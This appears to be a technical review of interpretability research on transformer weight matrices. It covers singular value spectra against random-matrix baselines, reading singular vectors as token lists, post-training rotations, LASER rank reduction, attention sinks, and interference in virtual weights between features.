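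They then compared each matrix's right singular vectors with the eigenvectors of the covariance of its input activations, recording the highest cosine for each singular vector. In an MLP matrix of BERT, vectors at both ends of the spectrum had cosines above 0.5, while those inside the random range had considerably lower ones. Chance alone would give a highest cosine of about 0.12 in 768 dimensions. But any training by gradient descent should produce some overlap, because each update to a weight matrix is a sum of terms built from its input activations. The overlap is therefore good evidence that training changed these directions, but weaker evidence that each one is a feature.

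In Pythia's published checkpoints, the large singular directions of every matrix type in one middle layer already overlapped with the activations after 1,000 training steps. The small singular directions of the MLP matrices overlapped substantially with them only late in training.

To test whether the directions matter, Staats and colleagues divided the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups by size. They set one group to zero in every layer of Pythia, for one type of matrix at a time, and measured the rise in perplexity on a corpus of books. They present the losses as graphs, so what follows is an order rather than a set of sizes:

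| Matrices changed | Effect of removing each tenth of the singular values |
|---|---|
| Query, key, value | Largest tenth worst; the loss shrinks steadily further down |
| Attention output | Little loss outside the largest values |
| MLP, both matrices | Largest tenth worst; the smallest tenth costs more than the middle ones |

How much removing a singular value changes the output depends on both the singular value and the size of the activations along its direction. This may explain the last row, even though removing a small singular value changes the matrix less than removing a medium one. The overlap with the activations suggests that they are large along the directions with the smallest singular values in these MLP matrices, and that training has shrunk some of the strongest inputs without eliminating them.

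Whether a direction that training shrinks stands out also depends on the matrix's shape. In a square random matrix it doesn't, because some singular values are already near zero. An MLP matrix that expands its input fourfold has no singular values below 0.5 at initialization, on the scale used above, so a singular value of 0.2 is as much an outlier as one of 1.8.

*Small Singular Values Matter* also reports an experiment in which BERT was fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, with one tenth of the singular values removed from all matrices except the embeddings. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the spread of five random seeds, but removing it afterwards sharply reduced accuracy. The abstract of the paper's final version adds that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential tenth.

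Staats and colleagues conclude that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning. They use this to explain why some researchers found small singular values essential while Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) improved language models by removing them. The experiment doesn't quite support this conclusion, because the first arm fine-tunes the model after removing the values, so training can repair the damage. A fairer comparison would measure the loss immediately after removal in both arms. Their Pythia result also shows that the smallest MLP singular values matter without fine-tuning. They also warn that pruning an aligned model could erase its alignment. This is plausible, but BoolQ accuracy doesn't test it.

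The paper's appendix describes small image classifiers, including one whose first two layers kept their random initial weights. That network reached 46% accuracy, compared with 53.5% when all layers were trained. When the singular values that made up 80% of the total in the first two layers were removed, the fully trained network still reached 50%, but the one with random layers fell to chance. The spectra of those random layers fit the Marchenko–Pastur law by construction, yet the network depended on the layers because later ones had been trained to use their outputs. Agreement with the law is thus a sign that training left a matrix unchanged, but the matrix may still be important and unsafe to remove.

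### Whether independent entries are the right comparison

The Marchenko–Pastur law assumes independent entries, but the entries of trained weight matrices are strongly correlated. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* acknowledges that applying random matrix theory to them may seem odd. The law can still serve as a null model, which is supposed to be false when there is structure. But rejecting it shows only that the entries aren't both independent and similarly distributed, which can happen for uninteresting reasons.

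The Marchenko–Pastur law can fail because of the way a network combines its matrices. Even with random weights, attention scores are products of shared matrices, so they aren't independent. Hayase, Collins and Karakida, in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, point out that earlier work had treated attention as a random matrix with independent entries and concluded that its squared singular values follow the law. The law also fails for simpler products. When two $d \times d$ random matrices whose entries have variance $1/d$ are multiplied, the entries of the product also have variance $1/d$, so the law would put the upper edge of the singular values at 2. The true edge is about 2.6, and some 6% of the singular values lie above 2. At width 768, a researcher who used 2 as the cutoff would mistake more than forty directions of pure noise for learned ones.

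Large individual entries are another uninteresting cause of outlier singular values. In a $d \times d$ matrix, an entry more than $\sqrt d$ standard deviations from zero acts as a planted signal and produces an outlier by itself. Whether entries get this large depends on the tails of their distribution. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) argues that the entries of well-trained matrices usually follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails are light enough for the law to hold. At width 768, for example, the largest of about 590,000 Laplace entries would be around 9 standard deviations from zero, well short of the 28 needed to produce an outlier.

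Randomly permuting the entries of a trained matrix and recomputing its singular values tests whether an outlier comes from the sizes of the entries or their arrangement. Shuffling changes only the arrangement, so an outlier that survives comes from the sizes, and one that disappears came from the arrangement. This test is especially useful for the heavy-tailed phase, because Martin and Mahoney model strongly correlated weights as if they were independent entries from a heavy-tailed distribution, and the two kinds of matrix can have similar spectra. Shuffling would remove a heavy tail caused by correlations but preserve one caused by heavy-tailed entries.

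But shuffling also evens out differences in scale between rows. If some neurons have larger weights than others, the original matrix will have larger top singular values than the shuffled one, even if it has no other structure. Permuting entries only within each row preserves the row sizes, so they no longer affect the comparison.

For products, attention and Jacobians, a randomly initialised model is the better baseline. Running the same analysis on it with the same prompts reproduces the dependence that the architecture creates, but not the changes in scale that training causes, such as weights shrinking under regularisation. Because some of the Llama matrices were strongly regularised, Staats and colleagues fitted the law to each matrix's own variance.

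Estimating the noise level from a trained matrix's total variance sets it too high, because that variance includes the signal. If large outliers account for 20% of the sum of squared singular values, the estimate is 12% too high, and both edges of the predicted noise range rise by the same proportion. For a matrix with four times as many columns as rows, the lower edge rises from 0.50 to 0.56, so ordinary noise between those values looks like a set of small outliers. Shuffling the entries doesn't help, because it preserves the total variance. Estimating the noise from the median singular value mostly avoids the error, but only if the middle of the spectrum is noise. That may not be true of Pythia's query, key and value matrices, where removing even the middle singular values raised perplexity.

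## Singular vectors of weight matrices and the effect of removing them

Some low rank in a transformer comes from the architecture and holds whatever the weights are. An attention head decides how much one token position attends to another by computing a score from their residual-stream vectors $x$ and $x'$. Leaving out bias terms and a constant scale factor, the score is

$$(W_Q x)^\top (W_K x') = x^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x'.$$

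In the smallest GPT-2, a head's query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ each have 64 rows. Their 768 × 768 product $W_Q^\top W_K$ therefore has an algebraic rank of at most 64, as does the value-output product $W_O W_V$. At least 704 dimensions of $x$ have no effect on that head's score. But a layer has 12 heads, and 12 × 64 = 768, so together they can still read the whole residual stream.

### Factors that the function doesn't determine

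For any invertible 64 × 64 matrix $M$, replacing $W_V$ with $M W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O M^{-1}$ leaves the head's function unchanged, because the two changes cancel in the product. Replacing $W_Q$ with $M W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $M^{-\top} W_K$ leaves every score unchanged. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, cite a theorem that these changes, together with reordering the heads, are the only ones that preserve the function. The theorem assumes that all the factors have full rank and that no two heads share a query-key product, which is true of almost all weights.

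A factor's condition number can therefore have almost any value. Suppose a head has only two dimensions, the rows of $W_V$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the columns of $W_O$. Both factors have a condition number of 1. If we multiply the first row of $W_V$ by 1,000 and divide the first column of $W_O$ by 1,000, both condition numbers become 1,000, but the product's two nonzero singular values are still 1 and the head behaves exactly as before.

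Training can narrow this freedom by penalising the squared size of the weights. For a given product, the factors that minimise this penalty are balanced, meaning that their singular values are the square roots of the product's. A real model's factors may not be balanced, so computing the product is safer. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that scaling one factor up and the other down also changes their gradients in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change even when the function stays the same.

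Most recent models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The score for two tokens a distance $\Delta$ apart becomes $x^\top W_Q^\top R_\Delta W_K x'$, where $R_\Delta$ rotates the head's dimensions in pairs. A change of coordinates cancels in this score only if it commutes with all these rotations. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves one rotation and one scale factor per pair, or 64 free parameters for a 64-dimensional head instead of 4,096. Rotary encoding does not restrict changes of coordinates between the value and output matrices.

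Scaling a single pair is still allowed, so the condition number of $W_Q$ remains arbitrary. The query-key product now also varies with distance, and *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) treats it as a family of matrices, one for each distance $\Delta$. The singular values of $W_Q^\top W_K$ without the rotation describe only the case $\Delta = 0$, in which a token attends to itself.

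Many models also let several query heads share one set of keys and values, and the heads in such a group must change coordinates together. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts the query-key parameters that remain undetermined. With 32 heads of dimension 128 in 8 groups, as in Llama 3 8B, rotary encoding and sharing reduce their number from 524,288 to 1,024.

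The choice of coordinates makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can affect rounding error. *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses the value-output freedom to find coordinates in which rounding the weights does less damage. It does not use the query-key freedom, because rotary encoding leaves too few free parameters to suppress large outliers.

As part of the normalisation before each head, the model multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. Folding that scale into the weights leaves the model's outputs unchanged but changes the singular values and vectors of the product matrix, so two analyses of the same head can disagree if only one folds it in.

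### Reading singular vectors as token lists

In 2022 Millidge and Black reported that the singular vectors of many GPT-2 weight matrices can be read as lists of related words. Their method uses only the weights. It takes the singular value decomposition of a matrix, picks the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream, multiplies each by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The sign of a singular vector pair is arbitrary, so the lowest scores matter as much as the highest. For one vector in a late head of GPT-2 medium, the tokens at one end of the ranking were words about fire and those at the other end were words about ice.

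The method worked on value-output products and on both MLP matrices. In the later layers, about 70–80% of the 50 leading vectors gave a coherent list. In the first few layers, most did not, and the vector with the largest singular value usually just separated common tokens from rare ones. The method failed on query-key products. Millidge and Black suggested that these handle syntax more than meaning, so their vectors cannot be naturally read as words.

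Two tests support the finding. Random Gaussian matrices gave no coherent lists, so the unembedding matrix doesn't make every direction look meaningful. Removing the fire vector from its head lowered the probability of "fire" after a suitable prompt much more than removing other vectors did, and removing a vector for ice raised that probability. Removing a vector rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many layers do similar work.

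The percentages are less certain. Millidge and Black labelled 960 vectors by hand, using a subjective threshold, and then had GPT-3 label more. The hand labels became less coherent as the singular values shrank, but GPT-3's labels stayed about equally coherent over the first 30 vectors.

Commenters objected that nearly equal singular values make individual vectors unstable, and Millidge replied that the values in these heads were reasonably well spaced. Another objection was that coherent lists are easy to get. Latent semantic analysis, an old method in information retrieval, takes the singular value decomposition of a table of word counts per document and also produces recognisable topics, although the table performs no computation. A coherent list may therefore reflect which words occur together in text rather than a specific mechanism in the head.

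The Gaussian control doesn't address this second objection, because there is no reason to expect a random direction to follow word co-occurrence. A stricter test would draw random vectors with the same covariance as the model's activations and measure how often they give coherent lists.

The unembedding matrix also has interpretable singular vectors, which *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reads as token lists. Cancedda (2024) found in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* that the first singular vector in Llama 2 mostly reflects token frequency. This probably explains why the leading vector of many GPT-2 matrices separates common tokens from rare ones. Even a small component along such a strong unembedding direction will dominate a vector's token list.

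Later studies mostly build on the method. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) applied it to heads that are active mainly on code or non-English text, and found that some of them write topic-related words. *Beyond Components* (2025) argues that individual singular directions reveal clean sub-computations. For query-key products, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) doesn't need token lists. If $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the singular vectors of the product, the score is

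$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,(x\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x'),$$

and $x$ and $x'$ are themselves sums of the outputs of earlier components. A researcher can therefore see which components and which singular directions produced the attention on a given prompt.

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested how well token lists predict causal effects in Gemma 2 2B. They added a direction to a layer's output and compared the resulting change in the logits with the direction's token scores. For MLP directions, the rank correlation was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, between 0.35 and 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and 0.91 in the final layer. A token list from an early layer is therefore almost no help in predicting how the direction affects the output. Early layers produce output in a format that later layers still have to convert, which may also be why early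 vectors look incoherent.

Their other main result is harder to accept. They split each matrix into blocks of columns, took the leading singular vectors of each block, and found that these captured more of the layer's output on real text than the singular vectors of the whole matrix did. For attention output at layer 18, the average share of the squared output was 38% per block vector and 10% per whole-matrix vector. With eight vectors in each set, as in the default settings, the block vectors' shares would add up to about 304%. Shares along perpendicular directions can't total more than 100%, so the block vectors must overlap heavily, and the average counts the same output several times. The whole-matrix vectors are perpendicular, and eight of them at 10% each would cover about 80% of the output.

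### Features that aren't perpendicular

The singular value decomposition always returns perpendicular vectors, even if the matrix responds to features that aren't perpendicular. Suppose a matrix detects two features with unit directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ and writes perpendicular unit vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ in response:

$$A = w_1 f_1^\top + w_2 f_2^\top, \qquad f_1 \cdot f_2 = 0.5.$$

The right singular vectors point along $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$, with singular values $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$ and $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. Neither vector is one of the features. If the features were dogs and cats, the first vector would look like "pets" and the second like a contrast between dogs and cats. Both would give coherent token lists, though the matrix has no separate detector for pets.

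If the first feature is ten times stronger than the second, the first singular vector almost coincides with $f_1$. The second singular vector must be perpendicular to the first, which puts it about 30° away from $f_2$. Each later vector has to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so this distortion tends to grow as the singular values decrease. The output singular vectors must also be perpendicular to each other, and the decomposition has to satisfy both constraints at once.

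Singular vectors are also limited in number. A head in the smallest GPT-2 has at most 64 but may respond to hundreds of features. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a language model represents more features than it has dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces have room for very many nearly perpendicular vectors, and a singular vector is then at best a useful average of several related features. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit because their dictionaries can contain more directions than the space has dimensions.

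### How post-training changes singular values and vectors

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2025) compares the weights of base models with those of instruct and reasoning models derived from them. The instruct models were trained further on following instructions, and the reasoning models on long chains of reasoning written by a larger model. Within each type of matrix, the ratio of each singular value to the matching one in the base model was nearly constant over the largest 90% of the singular values and across layers.

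| Base model | Instruct, all matrices | Reasoning, $W_O$ | Reasoning, other matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.90–0.91 | 1.36 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.90–0.91 | 1.38 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.99 |

Weight decay shrinks all weights by the same factor at each training step, so it could explain a uniform ratio of 0.9 but not the increase in the attention output matrix $W_O$, which is similar in all four reasoning models. Value matrices barely changed in those models, so the increase isn't just a shift of scale from the value matrices to $W_O$.

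When He and Cao replaced a descendant's singular values with rescaled ones from its base model, performance changed only moderately. The 1.5B instruct model went from 85.1% to 85.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 30.4% to 26.0% on a harder science test. The important change, they argue, is in the singular vectors. They write the new weights as

$$W_{\text{post}} \approx (U_{\text{base}}\,Q)\,(\alpha\,\Sigma_{\text{base}})\,(V_{\text{base}}\,Q)^\top,$$

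where $\alpha$ is the scale factor and the same rotation $Q$ applies to the left and right singular vectors. Restoring the base model's right singular vectors in the attention matrices while keeping the new left ones reduced accuracy to 0%, with nonsensical output. Applying the left vectors' rotation to the right vectors as well brought GSM8K accuracy back to 84.5%.

However, a shared rotation is what almost any small change to a matrix would produce. If a small error matrix $E$ has entries $e_{ij} = u_i^\top E v_j$, the $j$-th singular vectors turn towards the $i$-th by angles of about

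$$\frac{\sigma_j e_{ij} + \sigma_i e_{ji}}{\sigma_j^2 - \sigma_i^2} \;\;\text{(left)}, \qquad \frac{\sigma_i e_{ij} + \sigma_j e_{ji}}{\sigma_j^2 - \sigma_i^2} \;\;\text{(right)}.$$

These angles are largest when $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are close, and then the two expressions are almost equal. In the extreme case of the identity matrix, rotating both sets of vectors by $Q$ gives $QQ^\top = I$, so the matrix is unchanged, whereas rotating only one set gives $Q$, which may be very different from $I$.

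The failed restoration is weak evidence that the rotation is the core of post-training. Mixing new left vectors with old right ones breaks the pairing between the matrix's input and output directions, even if the matrix has barely changed. The arbitrary signs of singular vectors could cause the same damage, since a component has the wrong sign in the mixed matrix if the software flips both of its vectors between the two decompositions. Repeating the analysis on base weights with added random noise of the same size as the post-training update would show how much of the pattern is specific to post-training. He and Cao instead compare with a separately pretrained model, whose weights differ far more.

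### Removing small singular values to raise accuracy

Sharma, Ash and Misra, in *The Truth Is in There* (2023), improved the accuracy of language models by deleting most of a weight matrix. Their method, LASER, replaces one matrix with its best low-rank approximation, without further training. For each task, they searched over the layers, the two MLP matrices and the share of the rank to keep. They chose the best combination on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The table's third column describes the matrix they changed in GPT-J, which was always an MLP input matrix. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and layers numbered 0 to 27.

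| Task | GPT-J accuracy | Layer, share of rank kept | Llama 2 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 13.1 → 24.0 | 27, 1% | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| WikidataQA (facts) | 51.8 → 65.9 | 27, 1% | 59.5 → 62.0 |
| HotPotQA (multi-step questions) | 19.6 → 19.5 | 27, 10% | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 50.2 → 56.2 | 24, 1% | 59.3 → 64.5 |
| Gender from a biography | 70.9 → 97.5 | 14, 1% | 75.5 → 88.4 |
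| Profession from a biography | 75.6 → 82.1 | 18, 1% | 85.0 → 86.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 54.9 → 55.6 | 7, 80% | 50.5 → 56.2 |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1 → 38.3 | 26, 1% | 44.8 → 63.4 |

On CounterFact, accuracy improved most for the facts that appear least often in GPT-J's training data. Sharma and colleagues then examined the questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after the small singular values were removed. The full model usually answered these with a common word such as "the". When they kept only the small singular values, the model gave either a common word or a wrong answer of the right type, such as one language in place of another. They propose that the large and small components produce different answers, and that combining these conflicting answers yields a generic word. Removing the small components would then allow the model to output a weakly learned fact.

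Some of their other results suggest a simpler explanation for part of the gain. A late layer may push the output towards common words, in which case almost any way of weakening it would help. Removing the whole matrix could also work better than leaving it intact, although the low-rank version did better still. Setting the smallest individual weights to zero, without any singular value decomposition, improved CounterFact accuracy in a similar way.

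Other gains may come from a model switching its default answer. On epistemic reasoning, a two-way choice, GPT-J and RoBERTa both started at exactly 37.1%, which suggests that each always gave the less common answer. Always giving the other answer would score 62.9%, and Llama 2 rose to 63.4%. On the gender task, GPT-J's accuracy rose by 27 points while its loss worsened from 3.86 to 4.20. Removing the singular vectors changed which of the two words was more probable without making the correct word more probable on average. The CounterFact result is more convincing because that task has many possible answers and the loss also improved.

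However, applying LASER to MLP input matrices worsened GPT-J's perplexity on its training corpus from 4.8 to 5.0. The best layer to reduce differed between tasks, and removing small components from early layers mostly did harm, so these components aren't simply noise whose removal would help every task.

To see how one cut can help and harm, let $g$ be the gradient of a logit difference (the correct answer minus its closest rival) with respect to the matrix's output. Removing a set $S$ of components changes the difference by roughly

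$$-\sum_{i \in S} \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,(g \cdot u_i).$$

The effect of removing a component depends on its singular value, the size of the input along $v_i$, and how sensitive the rest of the model is to $u_i$. The sign of the effect also depends on the task, because $x$ and $g$ do. Suppose the correct answer trails "the" by 0.5 and some components contribute −1.2 to the difference. Removing them puts the correct answer ahead by 0.7, and the question counts as solved. On another task the same components might contribute +1.2, and removing them would turn narrow successes into failures.

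LASER's results are compatible with the losses that Staats and colleagues measured when they removed Pythia's smallest MLP singular values. LASER changes one matrix and selects the reduction that helps a particular task, whereas they removed singular values from every layer and tested on general text.

### Small directions that control attention

Cancedda found that directions with small singular values can be essential. He took the singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix in Llama 2 and studied the 5% of right singular vectors with the smallest singular values (256 of 5,120 in the 13B model). Anything a layer writes in these directions has little direct effect on the logits, so a logit lens barely shows it.

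Removing these directions from the residual stream after an early layer greatly increased the model's loss because the model uses them for an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute puts most of its weight on the first token. In the 13B model, the MLP in layer 3 writes a very large vector at that token, almost entirely within the weak 5%. Later heads can use this vector to direct unneeded attention to the first token, and copying from it barely affects the prediction.

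Two experiments support this account. First, Cancedda swapped the weak components between different texts at the same position instead of removing them. The first token's residual stream is the same in every text, so the swap disturbed every token except the first, and the sharp increase in loss disappeared. Second, he removed the weak components from the first token alone, and the sharp increase returned.

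Cancedda then kept the weakest 5% and removed the next 25% of directions after layer 12. The loss rose from 2.47 to 2.74. He describes this as low, but it corresponds to a 31% increase in perplexity, so those directions also affected the model's predictions. The effect of keeping the weakest 5% is clearer in the generated text. When he kept them and removed 10% of directions after layer 3, the model still wrote coherent text about grizzly bears, whereas removing a random 10% made it repeat one question over and over. Cancedda tested only Llama 2 base models, and attention sinks may form differently in other models.

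### Low-rank models that match only on familiar data

A low-rank approximation can also look accurate because performance on the test data doesn't depend on the directions it discards. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. They collected the second layer's keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences, found their leading singular vectors, and projected all keys and queries onto those directions.

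The simplified model, with only four dimensions, made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. An eight-dimensional version failed at nesting depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The leading directions captured coarse properties, such as whether the depth was odd or even, while the original also relied on finer distinctions that account for less of the variance.

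The same gap appeared in four-layer models that Friedman and colleagues trained on Java functions. Keeping 16 of 64 key and query dimensions in one head reduced agreement with the original to 75% on repeated words in Java, and to as little as 61% in programming languages absent from training. The head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. Agreement fell less on whitespace and keywords, probably because nearby characters are enough to predict them. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap.

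Fitting the directions to more varied data might help, but an important feature can account for little of the variance even when the data include it. A simplified model can also perform better than the original, which would lead anyone studying it to overestimate how well the original generalises. When Friedman and colleagues forced each bracket to attend only to its highest-scoring match, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deep nesting.

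Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, found a further problem using the same kind of bracket language. They proved that a two-layer transformer can predict optimally with many different attention patterns, including a uniform one, provided that matching brackets cancel each other's effect on later predictions. In their experiments, ordinary training usually didn't produce the tidy pattern that a programmer would write. They also proved that pruning a large enough random transformer can approximate any given transformer, so a matrix that looks random on its own may be part of a working algorithm. Both studies used small models and artificial or narrow tasks. A low-rank description of a larger model can be checked in a similar way by running the truncated model on text unlike the text used to choose the rank, and comparing both its individual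 predictions and its average loss with the original's.

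## False connections between features that pass through narrow maps

Because singular vectors have to be perpendicular and features usually aren't, many researchers find the features first, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and then use the weights to work out how they affect one another. Suppose feature $i$ writes the direction $d_i$ into the residual stream, and feature $j$ in a later layer responds to the stream's dot product with $e_j$. The virtual weight from $i$ to $j$ is

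$$V_{ji} = e_j^\top M\, d_i,$$

where $M$ is the product of the matrices between them. On the direct path through the residual stream $M$ is the identity, so the virtual weight is just a dot product. On a path through an attention head, $M$ is $W_O W_V$.

Many virtual weights are nonzero even when the connection does nothing useful, because the features share a space with fewer dimensions than there are features. A large positive virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$ therefore does not necessarily mean that $i$ activates $j$.

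### Why unused connections aren't zero

Superposition means representing more features than a space has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. Take three features in a plane, with unit vectors 120° apart. Any two have a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the errors. But if the first two features are both active with strength 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when features are rarely active at the same time.

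The same problem arises with any number of features. Let the columns of $W$ be $n$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions. The matrix $U = W^\top W$ contains all their dot products. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$. At most $m$ of them are nonzero, so their squares, which add up to the sum of all the squared entries, total at least $n^2/m$. Subtracting the diagonal gives

$$\text{average squared off-diagonal entry} \;\ge\; \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}.$$

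For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the root-mean-square dot product is at least 0.20. When the number of features $n$ is much larger than the number of dimensions $m$, the lower bound on the mean squared dot product approaches $1/m$, which is the average for random directions. Training then can't reduce the average overlap much below chance, but it can change which features overlap.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap between correlated features can reinforce the signal. If "snow" and "December" usually occur together, evidence for one is also evidence for the other, so giving them similar directions can improve the average reconstruction. The paper finds that narrow spaces and weight decay favour this arrangement.

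### How large an accidental connection can be

The cosine between two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, and its square follows a Beta$(\tfrac12, \tfrac{d-1}{2})$ distribution. The table gives the typical largest cosine, ignoring sign, among many unrelated pairs.

| Dimensions | Standard deviation | Largest of a million pairs | Largest of a billion pairs |
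|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.088 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.077 | 0.096 |

A thousand features in one layer and a thousand in another already make a million pairs. In 128 dimensions, a researcher who looks up the strongest connection will therefore find a cosine of about 0.42 even if none of the features have anything to do with one another. A big entry in a large table is weak evidence by itself. (Virtual weights also depend on the lengths of the vectors, so the comparison requires dividing by the lengths first.)

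*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) applies this baseline to the MLP neurons of GPT-2 small. Each neuron reads one direction of the residual stream and writes another, so the virtual weight between two neurons is a single dot product. Among about 620 million pairs, Wang found 140,927 with a cosine of at least 0.2 in either direction, compared with the 14 predicted by chance.

That comparison assumes the neurons' directions are spread evenly over all 768 dimensions. If they are concentrated in fewer, the average squared cosine is roughly one over the participation ratio of their covariance, and large cosines become more common. Directions spread evenly over about 335 dimensions would produce as many pairs above 0.2 by chance as Wang counted. But they would produce only about 13,000 pairs above 0.23, whereas GPT-2 small has 78,861, so uneven spread alone probably doesn't explain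 the strongest connections. On ordinary text, the activations of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 also had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

### Interference weights in a toy model

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) at Anthropic studied accidental connections in networks small enough for the right answer to be known. They consider two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed weight and the weight an ideal, uncompressed network would have. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it alone lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

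Their simplest network copies 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Only the diagonal entries of $W^\top W$ copy features to their outputs, and the off-diagonal entries are interference. When the network was trained again from a different random seed, the useful weights were large and positive in both versions, but the interference weights were unrelated. This suggests testing for interference in real models by checking which weights recur across seeds, although correlated features could produce overlaps that also recur.

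In this network the useful weights are mostly larger, so a cutoff by size would find them. A harder version has 128 features in 16 dimensions and approximates a sparse matrix of connections instead of copying each feature. Its useful and interfering weights overlap in size, so no cutoff separates them.

The size of a weight can even be misleading. In another version, Olah and colleagues divided the features into two sets that were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. Overlap between features that never occur together does no harm, so training puts no pressure on the weights to remove it.

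One remedy is to weight each connection by how the features are used. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines the effective interference between features with directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ and activations $z_i$ and $z_j$ as

$$I_{ij} = (d_i^\top d_j)\;\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j].$$

Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.05 have an effective interference of 5 if both are always active at strength 10 each, while two features with a cosine similarity of 0.4 have an effective interference of 0 if they are never active together.

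Olah and colleagues tried similar scores and found them more promising for recovering most of the loss benefit than for finding every useful weight. They call their results preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later trained a ranking of the virtual weights in the same kind of toy model. The ranking filtered out interference better than the other methods tested, and removing the lowest-ranked weights brought the loss below the full network's.

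### Which connections matter in a small language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same effect in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. The model has a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has no normalisation, so every path between its nonlinear steps is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a 4,096-feature transcoder, a network that imitates an MLP using a larger set of sparsely active features, and kept the remaining error as a separate correction. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights.

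They give each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to a token with probability $p$, it is

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p(1-p)\big].$$

If the source has an activation of 1, a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 20% scores 0.08. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.001% scores only 0.000045, almost 1,800 times less, because tripling the logit contribution to such an unlikely token barely matters.

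A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss from removing it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Estimating the sign takes a lot of text because the same weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

The clearest example of interference involves the token "IN", which occurs near the end of ACETYLCHOLINE. Its largest direct virtual weight to the output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so raising the probability of "utions" can only increase the loss. This weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" down the list and "E", the correct continuation, up to second place. The path runs directly from tokens to logits without involving the transcoder, so poorly extracted features can't explain the interference.

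Large weights can be helpful or can be interference. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights connect to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But a feature that responds to the ends of French words has its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens, where they are harmful. Sorting the French feature's weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic-script tokens down the ranking, but some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

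Two virtual weights can also cancel. One feature that responds to line breaks in code combines an attention signal for code with negative weights from other whitespace tokens. Its large weights from token positions wrongly suggest that it also depends on position. Position reaches the feature through attention too, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant value.

Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Effectiveness was also a much better guide than size to which weights to remove:

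| Virtual weights removed, least effective first | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

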